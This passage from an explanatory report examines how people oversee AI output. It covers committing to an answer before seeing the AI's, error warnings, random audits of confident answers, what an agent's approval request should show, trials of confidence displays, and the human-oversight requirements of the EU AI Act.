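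A related approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, along with two other ways to make them think before accepting advice: delaying the AI's suggestion and making them press a button to see it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't.

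Answering before seeing the AI's advice offers little protection if people readily give up their answer, as the radiologists in Pesapane's mammography experiment often did. It can also make people reject good advice. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's choice. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. Their first answers were right only 37% of the time, so many would have done better to switch.

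The extra time needed to form an independent answer first depends on the task. A radiologist has to examine the scan anyway, so grading it first adds little work. Someone reviewing a 300-line program would have to write it again, which would defeat the purpose of using an assistant. A faster option is to hide the score until the reviewer has read the program and listed the parts that look doubtful. The organization could then use these lists to count how often reviewers dropped a justified doubt after seeing the score. None of the experiments described here tested this option, so an organization should try it on a small scale first.

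### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is cheaper than a new interface and takes only seconds to read. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants pretended to be doctors and decided whether tissue samples showed a fictional disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. They judged 60 samples with an AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong about ten of the first 60 samples, and those ten all had the same mix of cells.

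The table shows how often people misjudged samples with that mix.

| Experiment | What people read or saw | Wrong with AI advice | Wrong later, without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
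| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but never any AI advice | 4% (no advice) | 6% |

The general warning told people that AI can be biased and give wrong recommendations. It reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made no significant difference while the advice was on the screen. People who never had AI advice were wrong only 4% of the time, so even those who had read the warning often accepted wrong advice on samples they could have judged correctly.

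Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still helped later, because people who had AI advice without a warning differed significantly from people who never had advice, while people who had read the warning did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

They also recommend stressing the error rate over the accuracy rate. People who read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than those who read "80% correct", but this difference could easily be due to chance. Only the people who read "20% wrong" differed significantly from those given no information, and only in the second half of the assisted samples.

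In the first experiment, the warnings did not make people less accurate when the AI was right. In the city-photo experiment, by contrast, a warning that the AI was overconfident made people reject more of its right answers. The tissue task was easy enough that people could see for themselves when the advice was good, which may explain the difference.

People may follow wrong advice even when they know roughly how often the AI is wrong. In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice most often, yet they later estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. All ten of the AI's errors involved the same kind of sample, so a warning about that kind might have helped more. The value of such a warning, like that of the displays of accuracy on similar cases described earlier, would depend on whether it identified the kinds of cases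 the AI actually gets wrong.

### Checking a random sample of confident answers

An organization that lets most confident answers through can check a random sample of them to find out how many are wrong. If a share e of the answers is wrong and the reviewer recognizes a share d of the errors, the chance of finding at least one error in n answers is

1 − (1 − e × d)ⁿ

If 2% of answers are wrong and the reviewer recognizes every error, checking a sample of 150 answers has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one error. Finding none is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 2%. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 answers with no errors.

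The calculation depends heavily on the reviewers' skill. In Behzad and colleagues' income experiment, people caught about 16% of the AI's confident errors without a confidence score and 6% with one. If reviewers did that badly, the organization would learn very little from a sample of 150.

| Share of errors the reviewer recognizes | Chance of finding an error in 150 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
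|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 149 |
| 16% | 38% | 935 |
| 6% | 16% | about 2,500 |

Those participants were laypeople who had nothing to check the predictions against. An auditor should have access to original sources and more time than an ordinary overseer, and shouldn't see the confidence score. The organization can also plant known errors among the answers to measure how many the auditor catches. Without that measurement, an audit that finds no errors might mean only that the auditor missed them.

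Auditors should draw the sample at random from only the confident answers. If they pick answers that look suspicious, they will find more errors but won't learn how common errors are. Even a random sample of 150 is too small to test a very high confidence score precisely. If an AI displays 99% confidence but is wrong 2% of the time, the auditor can expect to find three errors. But an AI that was right 99% of the time would also make three or more errors in nearly one in five such samples.

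An audit also removes very few errors. If 200 of 10,000 confident answers are wrong, checking 150 at random will find about three errors and leave about 197. The audit mainly helps the organization judge whether it can safely keep letting such answers through. If the audit finds too many errors, the organization should check more widely. Where a single error would be unacceptable, somebody has to check every answer.

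### Approving the work of agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, and may ask a person to approve some of them. A high score for each step can give a misleading impression of the whole task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, and its errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

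or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of completing all 100 steps without an error, the agent would need to be about 99.95% reliable on each one.

In practice, errors are often not independent. If the only possible error were a misunderstanding at the start that ruined every step, the chance of a flawless task would be 99%. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake, and so still complete the task. An overseer therefore can't work out from the scores for individual steps how likely the whole task is to succeed. The developer has to measure that directly, by counting how often the agent completes similar tasks correctly.

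Suppose an agent has copied customer records to a new database and asks for permission to delete the old one, with "99% confident" beside the request. The overseer can't tell whether this means that the deletion command will work, that the copy is complete, or that the customer wanted the old database deleted. It would be more useful for the agent to report that the command permanently deletes 40,000 records, that the new database contains 39,998, and that nobody has tested the backup. The overseer could then see that two records are missing, however confident the agent was.

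An approval request should therefore show:

- the exact action, including what it will change and whether anyone can undo it
- the checks the agent has run and their actual results
- any earlier assumption that would make the action wrong if it were false
- how often the agent has completed similar tasks correctly, if it shows any measure of confidence at all

Where possible, the software that carries out an action should describe the action's effects, because the agent could describe them wrongly. The highlighted maze routes and the descriptions of puzzle pieces similarly helped people catch errors by giving them something to compare.

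Asking for approval at every step would probably make oversight worse. If 99 of every 100 requests are sound, the overseer will get used to approving them, and people are poor at spotting rare errors. It makes more sense to save requests for actions that could do harm or are hard to reverse, and to let the agent make changes that someone can easily undo.

### Testing a display before using it

An organization can't tell from published averages whether a confidence score will help its own overseers, but it can run a trial. It would collect finished work from the AI assistant, have experts find the errors, and then randomly assign overseers to one of three groups. All three would check exactly the same work:

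- one group would see no score
- one would see the AI's confidence score
- one would see evidence, such as quotations from sources or test results, with no score and no verdict on whether the work is correct

The third group is worth including because evidence without a verdict was the most promising display for unpractised raters in the DeepMind study.

It is important that every group reviews the same work. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the group that saw probabilities had predictions from one AI model, while the group that saw only predictions had a mixture from two. The predictions were right 60% of the time in both groups, but the errors may have been easier to spot in one group. The faulty labels in the fact-checking experiment show that the experts' answers also need checking.

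The trial should report separate catch rates for high-confidence and low-confidence errors, because a single average can stay level or rise even when overseers catch fewer of the high-confidence ones. It should also record how many correct answers the overseers rejected and how long they took. Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used logic questions from a law-school entrance test, shows why the trial should track correct answers as well as errors.

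| What people saw | Adopted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more errors than people who saw only predictions but adopted fewer right answers, so their accuracy was about the same. Each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong predictions, so the extra corrections amount to six out of 80. Cohen and colleagues didn't separate high-confidence errors from low-confidence ones, so the extra corrections could all have been of low-confidence errors.

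The AI's explanations helped a great deal with these logic questions, but not with the visual puzzles. In the DeepMind study, seeing an AI's reasoning and verdict led people to accept its mistakes. The results may differ because a logic question contains everything needed to check the explanation, while a fact-checker has to rely on outside sources. An organization should therefore test displays on its own kind of work.

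Asking overseers what they think of a confidence display is a poor substitute for measuring what share of the AI's errors they catch. In the visual puzzles, people rated the display with probabilities as the clearest, but they were not significantly more accurate with it than with predictions alone.

The trial also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, each group needs to make nearly 400 decisions about confident errors. Forty overseers could do this if each checked 200 pieces of work containing ten confident errors and ten low-confidence ones. In practice the trial would need more overseers, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. For comparison, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, planned for 2,000 people to detect a 1.4-point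 difference in accuracy. They published this plan and the outcomes they would measure before collecting data, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In this example, 10% of the work contains an error. If the real rate is much lower, overseers will probably be less alert in practice than in the trial. Drew's first experiment suggests that this matters, because CAD's misses did more harm when targets were rare. After a successful trial, the organization could plant a few known errors in ordinary work and correct any that the overseers miss before the work goes out.

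The organization can then put the results into the break-even formula for confident errors, along with the actual share of the AI's errors that are confident. If the formula shows that displaying the score would lead overseers to catch fewer errors, the organization should hide it from them but could still use it for routing. It should repeat the trial when the AI changes or the overseers gain experience, since practice changed which displays helped the DeepMind raters.

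### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but its article on oversight doesn't require a confidence display (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Developers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also supply each system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it.

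The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it mentions by name. Awareness alone may do little to prevent errors, since the general warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment didn't significantly reduce them while people had the AI's advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on AI providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a hospital that gives a radiologist too little time for each scan may encourage over-reliance whatever the software's maker does.

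For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, whatever the system's confidence. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

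Official technical standards could eventually give more detail on what an overseer's screen should show. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, and it covers companies' quality management.
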